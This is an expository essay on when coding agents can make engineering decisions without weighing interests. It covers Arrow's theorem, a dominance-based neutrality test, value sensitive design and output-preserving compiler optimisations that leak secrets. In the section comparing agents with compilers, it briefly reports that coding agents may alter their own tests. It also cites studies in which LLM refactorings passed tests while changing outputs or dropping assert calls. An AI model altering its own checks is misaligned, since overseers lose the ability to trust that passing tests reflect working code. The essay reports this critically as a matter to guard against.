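When interests rank the options differently, it is tempting to look for a fair formula that combines the rankings, which an agent could then apply without judging anything. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is no such formula for combining the rankings of voters. In a 2005 article in *Research in Engineering Design*, the philosopher Maarten Franssen argued that Arrow's theorem also applies to engineering design, with criteria such as cost and privacy in place of the voters. When there are at least three options and at least two criteria, no method that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

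- It works however the criteria happen to rank the options.
- It ranks all the options consistently, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
- If every criterion ranks A above B, the method does too.
- Whether A comes above B depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and not on which other options are available.
- No single criterion always gets its way regardless of the others.

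Suppose the clinic wants to remind patients of their appointments by email, text message or letter. Email is the cheapest, then texts, then letters. Patients are most likely to notice a text, then a letter, then an email. A sealed letter is the most private, then an email behind a password, then a text that lights up on a phone lying on a table. If the agent compares two options at a time and picks the one that is better on most criteria, email beats texts on cost and privacy, texts beat letters on cost and on being noticed, and letters beat email on being noticed and on privacy. The ranking is circular, so the agent could justify any of the three by choosing the order in which it compares them.

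There are ways to avoid the circle, but each has a drawback. The criteria may happen to agree closely enough that no circle appears, though the agent can't count on that. The clinic can put privacy first and use the other criteria only to break ties, but that is clearly a value judgement. The agent can also add up each option's positions, with one point for first place, two for second and so on. The lowest total wins. All three reminders then tie on six points. But if the agent leaves letters off the list, email beats texts by four points to five, so the agent could affect the result by deciding which options to mention.

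Engineers most often score each option on each criterion, then weight the scores and add them up. This uses more information than a ranking, and the engineering researchers Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued in 1999 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to it, because designers can compare degrees of preference directly. Franssen was not persuaded. An instrument can measure how many seconds a page takes to load, but not how strongly anyone should prefer a shorter wait to more privacy. Once someone supplies weights, the scores can be added up, but the weights are value judgements, just like a judgement about how bad a lockout would be.

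The remaining way out is to leave some options unranked. If the agent ranks one option above another only when the first dominates the second, its rankings never form a circle and it never needs weights, but it often can't choose between options. This is useful for delegation, because the cases it can't decide are the ones where somebody has to weigh interests against each other.

### The working test

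A decision is neutral relative to a list of interests when no reasonable weighting of those interests would change which options are acceptable. That definition is hard to apply directly, because people disagree about which weightings are reasonable. The working test is stricter and easier to check:

**List the interests and the people affected. The decision passes if the options are equal on every listed interest for every listed person, or if one option dominates the others.**

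The decision also passes if two options tie for first place and both dominate the rest, in which case the agent can choose either. In practice, the list of people will mostly consist of groups, such as patients who use screen readers or patients with slow phones.

Replacing the old sorting routine with a faster, equally correct one passes the test, because the new routine is better in one respect and worse in none. Choosing whether to show ten visits or twenty fails, because neither number is better for every group of patients. Choosing the locking threshold also fails, because lowering it protects some patients and shuts out others.

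Some decisions fail the test even though hardly anyone would disagree about them. If an agent could save a thousandth of a second by publishing everyone's prescriptions, doing so would improve speed but harm privacy, so neither option dominates. The test is strict because otherwise the agent would have to judge which trade-offs are obvious, and that is a value judgement it could get wrong. The agent doesn't always have to stop and ask about a decision that fails, since a written policy may cover it or the burden of asking may outweigh the benefit.

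Options are almost never exactly equal, so whoever writes the list should also say which differences are too small to count, such as anything under a twentieth of a second in load time. Rudner's problem also returns here, because every entry in the table is a claim that somebody accepted on incomplete evidence. The agent that installed the broken sorting routine believed the routine was faster and no worse in any other way, and if that had been true, the decision would have passed the test. A reviewer should ask how the agent knows that an option is no worse, and should require stronger evidence if a mistake could kill someone than if it could only put a menu in the wrong place.

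### Is the test trivial?

The working test compares the effects of the options, so a choice can be neutral even if everything in engineering affects something people care about. A sorting routine matters a great deal to a patient whose doctor relies on it, but two correct routines of the same speed affect her in the same way, so she has no reason to prefer one. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* takes up a related point from the philosopher Zina Ward. If a choice counts as value-laden whenever values helped to cause it or it affects things people value, then practically every choice in machine learning is value-laden, and the label is uninformative. Sterkenburg avoids this problem by looking at people's reasons for making a choice.

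Any decision passes the test if the list of interests is short enough. For example, keeping logs for 90 days passes if speed is the only interest listed and the extra logs don't slow the page. So nobody should call a decision "neutral" without saying which interests it is neutral for, and whose. If an agent reports that a choice is "neutral for speed and cost, for patients and doctors", a reviewer can see that privacy is missing. Once the list is fixed, the agent can't make a decision pass just by relabelling it.

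### Who writes the list

A harder objection is that writing the list is itself a value judgement. Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, makes a similar argument about the standards that scientists and programmers use to choose between theories or models. Treating men's bodies as the standard case made the Ambien trials simpler but harmed women, so even simplicity is not a purely technical standard. Anyone who defends a list of purely technical standards has to explain why those standards belong on it and others don't, and Johnson thinks the explanation will eventually appeal to social values. Sterkenburg finds parts of her argument too quick, because programmers do have reasons for choosing an algorithm that concern only how well it learns from data. But he agrees that acting on those reasons inevitably brings in other value judgements.

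The objection is correct, and it rules out any claim that a decision is neutral in itself. The test is still useful because the clinic can write one list and apply it to hundreds of small decisions. People then make the value judgement once, in advance, instead of an agent making it each time it picks a setting. The agent mustn't write the list alone, because it could then pass its own decisions by leaving out whatever they harm. Most established methods for compiling such lists involve asking the people affected.

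Reviewers can trust a fail even when the list of interests is incomplete, provided that its entries are right and nobody has come up with a better option. If speed favours one option and privacy favours another, adding a third interest can't remove the conflict. Reviewers should treat a pass as provisional, because adding an interest may reveal a conflict, as it did with the map when somebody thought of the street names.

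Rudner proposed that objectivity in science lies at least partly in being precise about which value judgements people are making and which others they might have made. He thought scientists who refuse to look at these judgements still make them, but haphazardly. A written list gives the clinic's patients something definite to correct. If a patient who shares a computer with her husband points out that the list omits privacy from others in the household, the reviewer can add it and check which earlier decisions still pass.

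## How to find out whom a choice affects

The clinic put household privacy on its list because the patient who shares a computer with her husband complained. It would be better to consider patients like her before the page goes live. Value sensitive design is a method for identifying the people a system will affect and what matters to them, and for using the results to make technical choices. Batya Friedman, a researcher at the University of Washington, and her colleagues have developed it since the 1990s.

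In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into three kinds of investigation. They use "value" to mean anything a person or group considers important in life, which is close to the meaning of "interest" in the clinic's list.

In a conceptual investigation, designers work at their desks, asking whom the system will affect, what each group could gain or lose, and what a word such as "privacy" should mean in this case. In an empirical investigation, they interview, survey or measure the people affected, and check whether what people do matches what they say. In a technical investigation, they study the system to see which values its features help or hinder and whether another design would do better. For example, some video systems that link offices blur the picture colleagues see of each other, which protects privacy but makes it harder to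 see who is around.

Designers are supposed to move back and forth between these, because each can change the results of the others. A coding agent can do the desk work and much of the technical work in minutes. The empirical part is harder, because the agent can't hear from patients unless somebody arranges it.

### People who never use the system

Direct stakeholders use a system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are the other people it affects, and designers often ignore them. Friedman and colleagues give the example of medical records software, which companies have often designed for hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy.

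The clinic's patients are direct stakeholders because they open the appointments page, but the page also affects people who never see it. When it stops working, a receptionist takes the calls, and those calls make other patients wait longer on the phone. One person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, like a receptionist who is also a patient. Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues suggest prioritizing people whom the system affects strongly and large groups whom it affects somewhat.

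One of their own studies shows how indirect stakeholders can change a list of interests. The researchers covered an office window with a large screen showing live video of the plaza outside, to test whether workers would benefit from it as they do from a real view. The obvious interests were the workers' health, mood and creativity. But the camera also filmed everyone who crossed the plaza, without their knowledge, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men were worried about their privacy, whether one person or millions would see the video. Men in the plaza were also more concerned than men who had sat in front of the screen, while the women in the two groups didn't differ. If the researchers had asked only the men in the office, they would have underestimated the problem.

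### The cookie study

An early test of the method concerned cookies. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser, which sends it back on later visits. Cookies let a site remember who has logged in, and they let a third party, such as an advertising company with content on many sites, recognise the same person on all of them. In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten (2001) examined how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies over five years from 1995.

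The researchers first had to decide what informed consent would mean for someone browsing the web. They drew partly on the Belmont Report, a set of American principles for research on human subjects, and arrived at five criteria:

- **Disclosure:** the person receives accurate information about the likely benefits and harms.
- **Comprehension:** the person understands that information correctly.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the decision.
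- **Competence:** the person has the mental, emotional and physical abilities needed to consent.
- **Agreement:** the person has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

Some of these are stricter than they look. *Cookies, Web Browsers, and Informed Consent Online*, a 2001 University of Washington lecture on the study, says that disclosure includes who will have access to the information and how long they will keep it. It also warns of a less obvious form of coercion, in which people have only one reasonable way to get a service they need. A patient who can see her appointments only by accepting the clinic's cookies may be in that position.

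The lecture also lists what the browsers offered:

| Date | Browsers | What users could do about cookies |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | Netscape 1.1 | Nothing, and they couldn't see them |
| Summer 1996 | Netscape 3.0, Internet Explorer 3.0 | Decline them one at a time |
| Summer 1997 | Netscape 4.0, Internet Explorer 4.0 | Turn them all off or, in Netscape, accept only some classes |
| Spring 1999 | Netscape 4.6, Internet Explorer 5.0 | Accept only some classes in Internet Explorer too |
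| Winter 2001 | Netscape 6.01 | View and delete them, and block them for chosen sites |

Browsers gave users more cookie options over time, but every version accepted all cookies by default. To change that in 1999, a user had to go through at least three levels of menus. Someone who installed a browser that year and left the settings alone was no better informed about cookies than someone who had done the same in 1995.

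The researchers named six remaining problems, including this default and the lack of any explanation of a cookie's purpose. The lecture proposes remedies for five. The sixth was that no browser told users when a site wanted to use a cookie, as opposed to storing one, and the slide lists three question marks as the remedy. Some repairs had become difficult or impossible because they required changes that the browser's programmers could no longer make.

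The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. A sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. Clicking an entry opened information about that cookie and the controls for managing it. While testing versions of this design, the team found that the five criteria were incomplete and added a sixth, minimal distraction. If a browser keeps asking about trivial cookies, people may stop paying attention before an important one arrives, or get so annoyed that they give every request the same answer.

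After privacy laws led websites to ask for consent in pop-up banners, users clicked whatever got rid of the banner fastest, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. *Ban Cookie Banners*, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, says the banners have reduced consent to a "hollow ritual". If a coding agent asked its developer to approve every small setting, the developer would probably also click whatever got rid of the request fastest.

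### Three sources of bias

Knowing how software comes to treat some people worse than others makes it easier to work out who might lose from a design. In a 1996 article, Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain people in favour of others. They described three sources of bias, all of which could affect the clinic.

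*Pre-existing bias* comes from institutions, habits and attitudes that predate the software. Suppose the clinic's receptionists have always written down a child's mother as the contact. If the agent lets only the recorded contact see a child's appointments, a father who is bringing up his daughter alone can't see her appointments.

*Technical bias* comes from the limits of the technology, or from the way designers translate human affairs into code. If the clinic's database can store only the 26 letters of the English alphabet, it may save a patient's name as "?ukasz" instead of Łukasz. A login form that compares names will then reject him when he spells his name correctly.

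*Emergent bias* appears only after people start using the finished system, usually because the users or their circumstances have changed. Suppose the agent adds a login code that arrives by text message and expires after one minute. All the patients live in town, where texts arrive within seconds. A year later, the clinic takes over a practice in a mountain valley where texts often take five minutes, so the patients there often can't log in.

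As with the ticked "keep me signed in" box, inspecting the code wouldn't reveal the problem, because the code stayed the same when the takeover changed who the patients were. A good reviewer might notice the assumption that texts arrive within a minute and ask who would suffer if they arrived later, but the answer can change from one year to the next.

Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of the system that matches American medical graduates with hospitals. It dates from the early 1950s, when few women trained as doctors. As more women did, more married couples needed two posts in the same area, and the system served them badly.

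A coding agent has usually finished its task long before a change like this happens. At the clinic, someone would have to remember that the one-minute limit depends on where the patients live. The agent could help by writing that assumption down where the people planning the takeover will see it.

### What gets engineers talking about values

Engineers who care about privacy may not bring it up when they are busy. *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies* (Shilton, 2011) describes two years in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, that built phone apps for recording people's movements, health and habits. Shilton was there both to study the team and to argue for values such as privacy and consent.

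The team built features that collected personal data much faster than features that restricted or deleted it. When Shilton asked why, the students said they were trying to produce a "functional" prototype, which for them included capturing data but not necessarily protecting it. Members of one project had discussed limiting how long they kept raw data. Their leader wrote that they should discuss a retention plan "at a later date", and they never put one in place.

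Shilton noticed that some routine activities, which she called *values levers*, did get the team talking about values. One was team members trying out the apps on themselves. A graduate student once showed her colleagues a map of her recent journeys, which revealed that she had been cutting through car parks and petrol stations to avoid the rush hour. They teased her for weeks. Another time, a colleague with access to her location data teased her for not leaving the house all weekend. She became the lead developer of the laboratory's privacy software, and said the second incident was part of the reason for her interest.

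Working with statisticians also prompted discussions of who should see the data. The computer scientists thought mainly about the system that carried the data, while the statisticians kept asking what it meant and how to present it, which raised the question of who would see it. Meetings with users could prompt similar discussions. When designers met HIV-positive people to discuss an app for recording drug use and sex, the participants had definite views on who should receive that information, in how much detail and under what conditions.

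The levers didn't always work. One student concluded from trials on campus that users "just don't care" about being tracked. A staff member who was shocked when she first saw her own movements on a map later got used to sharing them. The university's ethics board made the team discuss consent, but the designers lost respect for the board because it didn't fully understand what the apps collected. All this evidence comes from one laboratory. Shilton also counts her own advocacy as one of the levers, so it is hard to say how much the team would have discussed without her.

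Still, the fieldwork suggests that an agent working alone misses most of the occasions that would make a team start to worry. It can test the appointments page with invented patients, but it will never be embarrassed to find its own visit to a sexual health clinic on a colleague's screen, and no statistician will interrupt it to ask what the data is for. The agent does have one advantage. If somebody raised the subject, it would probably need only a few minutes to write the deletion code that the students never got round to.

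The clinic can create some of these occasions. A developer who is also a patient can try the page with her own record, and the clinic can instruct the agent to state where it stores each piece of personal data and who has access. Shilton found that the wording of such questions mattered. Students were confused when she asked who was in charge of the personal data, and one asked why it was important. When she asked where the data was and who could get at it, some gave precise answers, although others still had no idea.

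### Objections to the method

In a 2011 article, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that value sensitive design has no ethical theory for settling conflicts. It can reveal that patients want privacy and engineers want detailed logs, but it provides no way to decide between them. Without such a theory, designers may also treat whatever people want as right.

For most conflicts between two values, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to look for a design that respects both, and to have the stakeholders discuss the conflict if they can't find one. In one project, a simulation of how cities grow, the designers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and let users pick the results that mattered to them, such as how much farmland a plan would use up. That works for software that informs a public debate, because other people make the decision afterwards. But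 the clinic has to decide how many days to keep its logs, and it can't learn from interviews alone which interest should prevail. Brey (2009) describes value sensitive design as an approach within computer science rather than ethics, which suggests that anyone who wants an ethical theory has to supply one themselves.

The lack of a theory is less serious if the clinic uses the method only to compile its list, since the working test requires weights only when the options conflict. But a theory can also affect the list. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) found that different ethical theories helped people identify different issues in the same technology. A clinic that asks only what harm a design could do might get a shorter list than one that also asks what it owes its patients.

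In 2009, Christopher Le Dantec and two colleagues argued that designers who start from a ready-made list of values are likely to find the values on the list and miss what the people concerned would have said. They preferred to begin with people's own accounts, for instance by interviewing participants about photographs the participants had taken. Friedman and colleagues present their list of thirteen values, from human welfare to calmness, as an incomplete set of suggestions, and say that designers can equally start from a technology or a situation. But an agent given a form based on that list may well consider only those thirteen values.

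Their advice to ask interviewees why is a better answer to Le Dantec. They imagine an old person who dislikes the idea of video monitoring at home. She doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, because then they won't worry that she is lonely, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When asked why, she says she might have a new friend who is none of their business. A form with a row for "privacy" would record her objection but probably not the solution her answers suggest, which is to tell the family that she has a visitor but not who it is.

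Even a good list can go out of date. When manufacturers began to fill refrigerators with CFC 12 in the 1930s, nobody was asking what coolants did to the ozone layer. Van de Poel, who studied this case, later recommended making systems adaptable, flexible and robust to prepare for such changes in values. At the clinic, an adaptable log would have a retention period that staff can change without new code. A flexible one might let each patient choose whether the clinic keeps a record of her logins. Leaving patients' names out of the log would make it robust, because the clinic would have little to regret if people came to care more about privacy.

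### A checklist

A reviewer can ask these questions about a single decision, and an agent can answer them in draft before it delivers its work:

1. Who will use this, and who will see what it produces?
2. Who will never use it but appears in its data, shares a device with a user, or has to help when it fails?
3. What could each group gain or lose? Start with the people who could lose most.
4. Which of these answers are guesses? Check them with someone from the group, or with an advocate if its members can't speak for themselves.
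5. Where does each piece of personal data end up, and who has access to it?
6. What does the design assume about its users, and what event should make somebody check again?

AI models can help people with the first three. In a 2024 study, Zijie Wang and colleagues tested Farsight, a tool that uses a language model to suggest whom a planned AI application might affect and how it might harm them. After using it, the 42 participants, who all build such applications, were better at spotting harms on their own. Models have become far more capable since then, but the study measured whether the suggestions helped people, and a helpful list can still omit the person who could be harmed most.

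The clinic can test that for itself by interviewing patients and staff about a past project, having the agent list the affected groups without seeing the interview results, and counting the groups it missed. Even a very capable agent could miss the valley practice's patients if nobody told it about the practice.

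## Changes that leave a program's output the same

The clinic's agent began by splitting a long internal function in two, a change no patient or doctor could have noticed. Changes like this are behaviour-preserving, meaning the program gives the same outputs for the same inputs as before. They are the best candidates for neutral decisions, because if the page shows the same visits in the same order, it is hard to see how even a group that nobody thought to list could lose anything.

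Programmers have also delegated such changes to compilers for decades. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can carry out. Modern compilers also optimise the program, rewriting it to run faster or take up less space. A compiler may make thousands of these changes to one program without anyone approving them, and hardly anyone reads the result. An agent that tidies code without changing its output would seem to need no more supervision than a compiler does.

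### The line that erases a password

Suppose the clinic's login code contains this short function:

```
function log_in():
    password = read_password()
    check(password)
    password = 0      // erase the password
    return
```

The programmer wrote `password = 0` to clear the password from the computer's memory as soon as it was no longer needed. But nothing reads the variable after that line, so the line doesn't affect the function's result. Compiler engineers call it a dead store, because it stores a value that the program never uses. An optimisation called dead store elimination removes such lines. GCC, one of the two main compilers for the language C, does this by default whenever its optimisations are on.

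Without the line, the function accepts and rejects exactly the same passwords. Researchers have proved in several ways that dead store elimination never changes a program's output. But the password is still in memory when the function ends. The computer marks the function's working space as free without wiping it, so the password stays there until something else overwrites it. An attacker who can read memory through a flaw elsewhere in the program may find it.

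*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) traces the problem to the proofs, which model the state of the program but not the state of the machine that runs it. In the model, a function's variables cease to exist when the function returns, so a password still in memory isn't represented. The model also leaves out how long each step takes and how much power it uses, because language standards often don't specify either. In one bug report, a GCC developer stressed that the compiler was meant to preserve only what the C standard defines.

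D'Silva and colleagues describe three ways in which a correct optimisation can make a program less secure:

- **Persistent state:** secret data stays in memory longer than the programmer intended, as the password does. Inlining can have the same effect. It copies a short function into the one that calls it, to save the cost of the call, and the two then share one working space. A secret from the short function can last until the longer one ends.
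- **Undefined behaviour:** the C standard doesn't define the result of certain faulty operations, such as a sum too large for the computer to store, and compilers may assume that they never happen. If a programmer adds a check for such an overflow, the compiler can treat the check as pointless and delete it.
- **Side channels:** a programmer may put the same amount of arithmetic in two branches of a function, so that nobody can tell from the timing which one ran. If the compiler works out one branch's answer in advance, that branch finishes sooner.

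So a reviewer who knows only that a change leaves the output the same knows less about its effects than it seems. Removing the dead store makes the login very slightly faster but makes the patient's password easier to steal, so neither version is better in every respect.

### How often compilers do this

Security programmers have known for years that a compiler may remove code that erases secrets from memory, because removing it doesn't change the program's output, but they still have trouble preventing this. Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017) examined eleven open-source security projects in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*. Four used erasing techniques that could fail, and another four had an erasing function but didn't use it consistently.

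Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) spent about 1,500 hours reviewing 4,827 bug reports and Linux patches for *Silent Bugs Matter*. They found 122 security bugs, of 48 types, that compilers had introduced while obeying the rules of the language. About half could crash a program, a fifth could make the system hang and a fifth could leak information. The rest let something bypass a security check. The three classes from 2015 covered only 69% of these bugs. One of the Linux patches replaced an ordinary erasing command with a special one that compilers were supposed to leave alone. Developers later had to repair it twice, once because of an optimisation in GCC and once because of Clang, the other main C compiler.

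Cryptographic software is especially vulnerable to timing leaks, so programmers often write it to take the same steps whatever the secret key is. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is still true after the code is compiled. They compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor and ran 44,604 experiments. In several libraries, the compiler had made the steps depend on the key again, even where researchers had formally verified that the source code had no such dependence. Not every such dependence lets an attacker recover a key.

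These bugs are also hard to recognise. For *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers who had taken compiler courses judged 429 small programs from bug reports and disagreed about 60 of them. The final count was 280 compiler-introduced security bugs, of which only 8 mainly involved the handling of sensitive data. The paper's definition is broader than Xu's because it includes plain compiler mistakes. The researchers also selected programs that already looked suspicious, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

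Preventing these bugs makes programs slower. When Xu and colleagues restricted the optimisations responsible, GCC avoided or caught 61% of the bugs they had reproduced, but programs ran with 24% overhead. For Clang, the figures were 48% and 8%. Whoever chooses a compiler's default settings is therefore weighing the speed of everybody's programs against the security of those that rely on behaviour the standard doesn't guarantee. Most programmers accept the defaults without knowing that anyone made this judgement.

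### Why nobody can build a perfect checker

Deng and Namjoshi proved in *Securing A Compiler Transformation* that no tool can determine, for every program, whether a new version leaks more information than the old one, even when the only change is the removal of dead stores.

They divide a program's inputs into secret ones, such as a password, and public ones, such as a username. The attacker knows the code, sees the outputs and can read the program's variables when it ends. Take two different secrets, a and b, and one public input, c. Suppose the program gives different outputs for (a, c) and (b, c), or finishes both runs with different values in its variables. The attacker can then learn something about the secret, and (a, b, c) is a *leaky triple*. Now consider a change that turns program P into program Q:

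- The change is **correct** if P and Q give the same sequence of outputs for every input.
- The change is **secure** if every leaky triple of Q is also a leaky triple of P.

A secure change adds no new leaky triple, but it doesn't repair old leaks. The definition also doesn't account for how much information leaks. If P revealed the last four digits of a credit card number and Q revealed the whole number, the change could still count as secure.

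A removal is easy to check. Given P, Q and a list of the removed stores, a checker confirms that each store was dead and that the programs are otherwise identical. This takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's length, such as its square.

Checking that the removal is secure is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for all programs. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it. Take any program R that has no inputs or outputs, a secret input h and a new variable l, and write two programs:

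```
P:  run R;  l := h;  l := 0
Q:  run R;  l := h
```

Q is P without its last step, which is a dead store. If R stops, P ends with 0 in l, but Q ends with the secret in l, so removing the step adds a leak. If R never stops, neither program reaches the step that puts the secret in l, and neither leaks anything. The removal is therefore insecure exactly when R stops. A perfect security checker would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

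The problem is only slightly easier for finite-state programs, whose variables can take a limited number of values. A checker could in principle work through every combination of values, but 50 yes-or-no variables already have about a million billion combinations. Deng and Namjoshi show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for these programs, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The proof uses the same pair of programs, because deciding whether a finite-state program stops is already that hard. For finite-state programs without loops, the problem is co-NP-complete, which still makes a fast general method unlikely.

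### Removing only what is safe to remove

A compiler can avoid the problem by removing a store only when it can show that the removal is safe. Deng and Namjoshi give a polynomial-time algorithm for this. It first marks as *tainted* every variable whose value might depend on a secret. It then removes a dead store in three cases:

1. Every route from the store to the end of the program passes through another assignment to the same variable. If `password = 5` came straight after `password = 0`, the first line could go, because the second would still overwrite the password.
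2. The variable is untainted just before the store and at the end of the program, so it has no secret to leave behind.
3. The variable is untainted just before the store, every run that finishes passes through the store, and nothing can assign to the variable afterwards. The harmless earlier value then simply stays where it is.

Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the store. In the login function, it keeps `password = 0` because the variable is tainted just before that line and no later line overwrites it. The algorithm sometimes keeps stores that could safely be removed. For example, if a function needlessly read the same password into the same variable twice, the algorithm would keep the second store, which would slow the program slightly but wouldn't expose the password.

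Deng and Namjoshi also prove that some optimisations never add a leak of this kind. Two related examples are constant propagation and constant folding, in which the compiler replaces a variable or calculation with its value when it can work that out in advance, so 60 × 60 × 24 becomes 86,400. Every variable keeps the same value at matching points in the old and new programs. If two runs of the new program end with different values, the same two runs of the old one did too, so every leaky triple was already there. Static single assignment, another common step, can add a leak. It gives each assignment its own variable, so the 0 goes into a new place and the password stays in the old one.

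These proofs don't cover side channels such as timing, so Deng and Namjoshi's proof that constant folding is secure doesn't contradict D'Silva and colleagues, who present it as a risk. In the 2015 paper's timing examples, one branch becomes faster partly because the compiler has replaced a calculation with its result. This change is neutral if the list of interests covers only what an attacker can read in memory, but it may not be if the list also covers what an attacker can learn from timing.

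### Behaviour that nobody promised

A programmer or agent refactors source code by restructuring it without meaning to change what it does. Refactoring can open the same security gaps as compiling. It can also break things for people who rely on behaviour that the original programmer never promised. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once a system has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody" (Hyrum's law).

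The standard C++ sorting routine, for example, doesn't promise any particular order for items that tie, such as two visits on the same date. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) describes how engineers prepared to replace that routine with a faster one. The new routine could put ties in a different order, and a couple of thousand of Google's tests depended on the old order. Fixing them took about a year. In a few places the engineers had to bring back the old routine to give other teams time to adapt.

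The same thing could happen at the clinic, whose page shows dates but no times. Suppose a patient had two appointments on 2 November, and the doctor at the second halved the dose prescribed at the first. The old routine kept same-day visits in the order the database supplied them, latest first. A faster routine might sort the dates correctly but list the earlier visit first, which would put the higher dose at the top. For this patient, the two routines are equally good only if they also put same-day visits in the same order.

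The engineers found the hidden dependence by shuffling each list before sorting it, which LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization* proposes as a testing technique. A test that then fails was probably relying on an order that nobody had guaranteed. An agent could do this before it replaces a routine. It could also choose a stable sort, which keeps equal items in their original order. In Google's benchmarks, the stable C++ routine was 10 to 15% slower than the ordinary one and needed extra memory. Python and Java already sort stably by default.

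Other kinds of tidying cause similar trouble. *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (2020) cites a study of four Java components in which many of the changes that broke other people's programs were refactorings. Changing a default value can be just as disruptive. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites research in which changed defaults in scikit-learn affected 35% of the programs analysed.

### What passing tests can show

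Agents usually check a refactoring by running the project's tests. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how many errors this misses. They asked six language models to make small Python programs faster or simpler, and to return a program unchanged if they couldn't rewrite it safely. They then ran each program's old and new versions on at least 1,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites changed the output for at least one input. About a fifth of these faulty rewrites had passed all the original program's tests.

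The models, which included GPT-4o, are old, so the first result is weak evidence about current agents. The second should worry a reviewer more, because it is partly a result about tests. Having more tests didn't help much. A collection with an average of 21 tests per program missed slightly more of the faulty rewrites than one with 3. Google's engineers found faulty comparison code that worked on lists of 30 items but could crash on 31, because the library sorts short lists by a different method. Programmers who tested it on short lists saw nothing wrong.

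A refactoring can also remove a safeguard that ordinary inputs never trigger. *REFINE* (2026) evaluated several language models and found, using an automatic check, that only 57.1% of refactored outputs kept their critical "assert" and "fail" calls, which report an error when something is wrong. The check was based only on the text of the code, so some of the missing calls may still have been present in another form. A reviewer should still check whether each missing call was replaced.

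Comparing outputs would not have caught the missing `password = 0`, because the outputs are identical. Catching it requires a test for the erasure itself, such as searching the memory after login. That test should also be checked to make sure it works. For *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) interviewed a woman without formal software training who had used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told them. In her project, tests were checked by recreating the fault each was meant to catch and confirming that the test failed.

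### Which changes still pass

The safest changes are to comments, the layout of the code and the names of variables inside a function. For compiled languages, an agent can often prove that such a change is harmless by compiling both versions with the same settings and comparing the results. If the machine instructions are identical, the program's memory use and timing are also unchanged, and users have no reason to prefer either version.

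Splitting a function, merging duplicated code or deleting code that can never run usually changes the instructions, so it takes more to show that nobody loses. These changes pass the working test if four things are true:

- The code doesn't handle secrets, and nothing important depends on its timing.
- Every check and error message is still there.
- No other program or person relies on a detail that has changed, such as the order of ties.
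- The evidence that the outputs match is strong enough for what the software does.

The clinic's split function would pass if it only arranges visits on the page. If it also handled passwords, it might fail, because the new function could receive its own copy of the password and the existing line that erases the password would clear only the original.

The people affected include the programmers who read the code. Some find two short functions easier to follow than one long one, and others don't. A project's style guide often settles this. If it doesn't, the programmers can see the change and reverse it.

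### Where the comparison with compilers fails

"Coding agents are not compilers," Ferris and Bonilla write. Agents have to infer what people want when instructions are incomplete, their actions can have lasting effects on the environments they work in, and they may alter their own tests. A programmer who disagrees with a C compiler can look up what the C standard allows, but no such standard exists for "make it load faster". The agent has to decide which of the page's existing behaviours the developer wants to keep, and it may not consider the order of same-day visits.

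*CodeTaste* (2026) tested how well coding agents refactor real projects. The agents scored up to 70% for alignment with the intended change when the instructions described it in detail, but below 8% when they had to work out for themselves what to improve. A low score doesn't mean an agent broke anything, since there can be several good ways to tidy a program. But the results suggest that an agent following a precise instruction deserves more trust than one told to "clean this up".

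People also had decades to learn how to trust compilers. Once they could no longer read all the machine code, they developed correctness proofs, standard test programs, methods for checking individual translations and random testing. A compiler normally gives the same result for the same code and settings, so fixing a fault in one of its rules helps everyone who uses it. An agent, however, may restructure the same function differently on another run. It can get some of the compiler's reliability by making the change with a refactoring tool that applies fixed rules.

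Even a written standard doesn't prevent misunderstandings. Xu and colleagues surveyed 62 people with experience of C, and only 48% knew that compilers may assume undefined behaviour never happens. On a scale from 1 (the programmer) to 9 (the compiler), they rated responsibility for the resulting security bugs at 5.8 on average. A clinic and its agent's supplier could easily disagree in the same way about a lost password.

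An agent can read the comment "erase the password" and understand why the line is there, whereas a compiler discards the comment before it starts optimising and so treats the line as doing nothing. Many such lines have no comment, so the clinic could tell the agent that when it can't explain why somebody wrote an apparently useless line, it should leave the line in place and mention it to the developer.

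## Caching decisions

Adding a cache preserves a system's behaviour if serving saved copies of pages changes only the waiting time. Whether the clinic's cache meets this condition depends on what it stores, how it labels each copy, who shares the store and when a copy expires. The agent settled all of these when it added the cache, even if it listed the change only as "added caching".

### What goes into the key

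A cache stores each copy under a label, called the key, and later uses the key to find it. Suppose the agent uses the page's web address as the key, which is a common default. Every patient's appointments page has the same address, because the server identifies the patient from the cookie the browser sends with the request.

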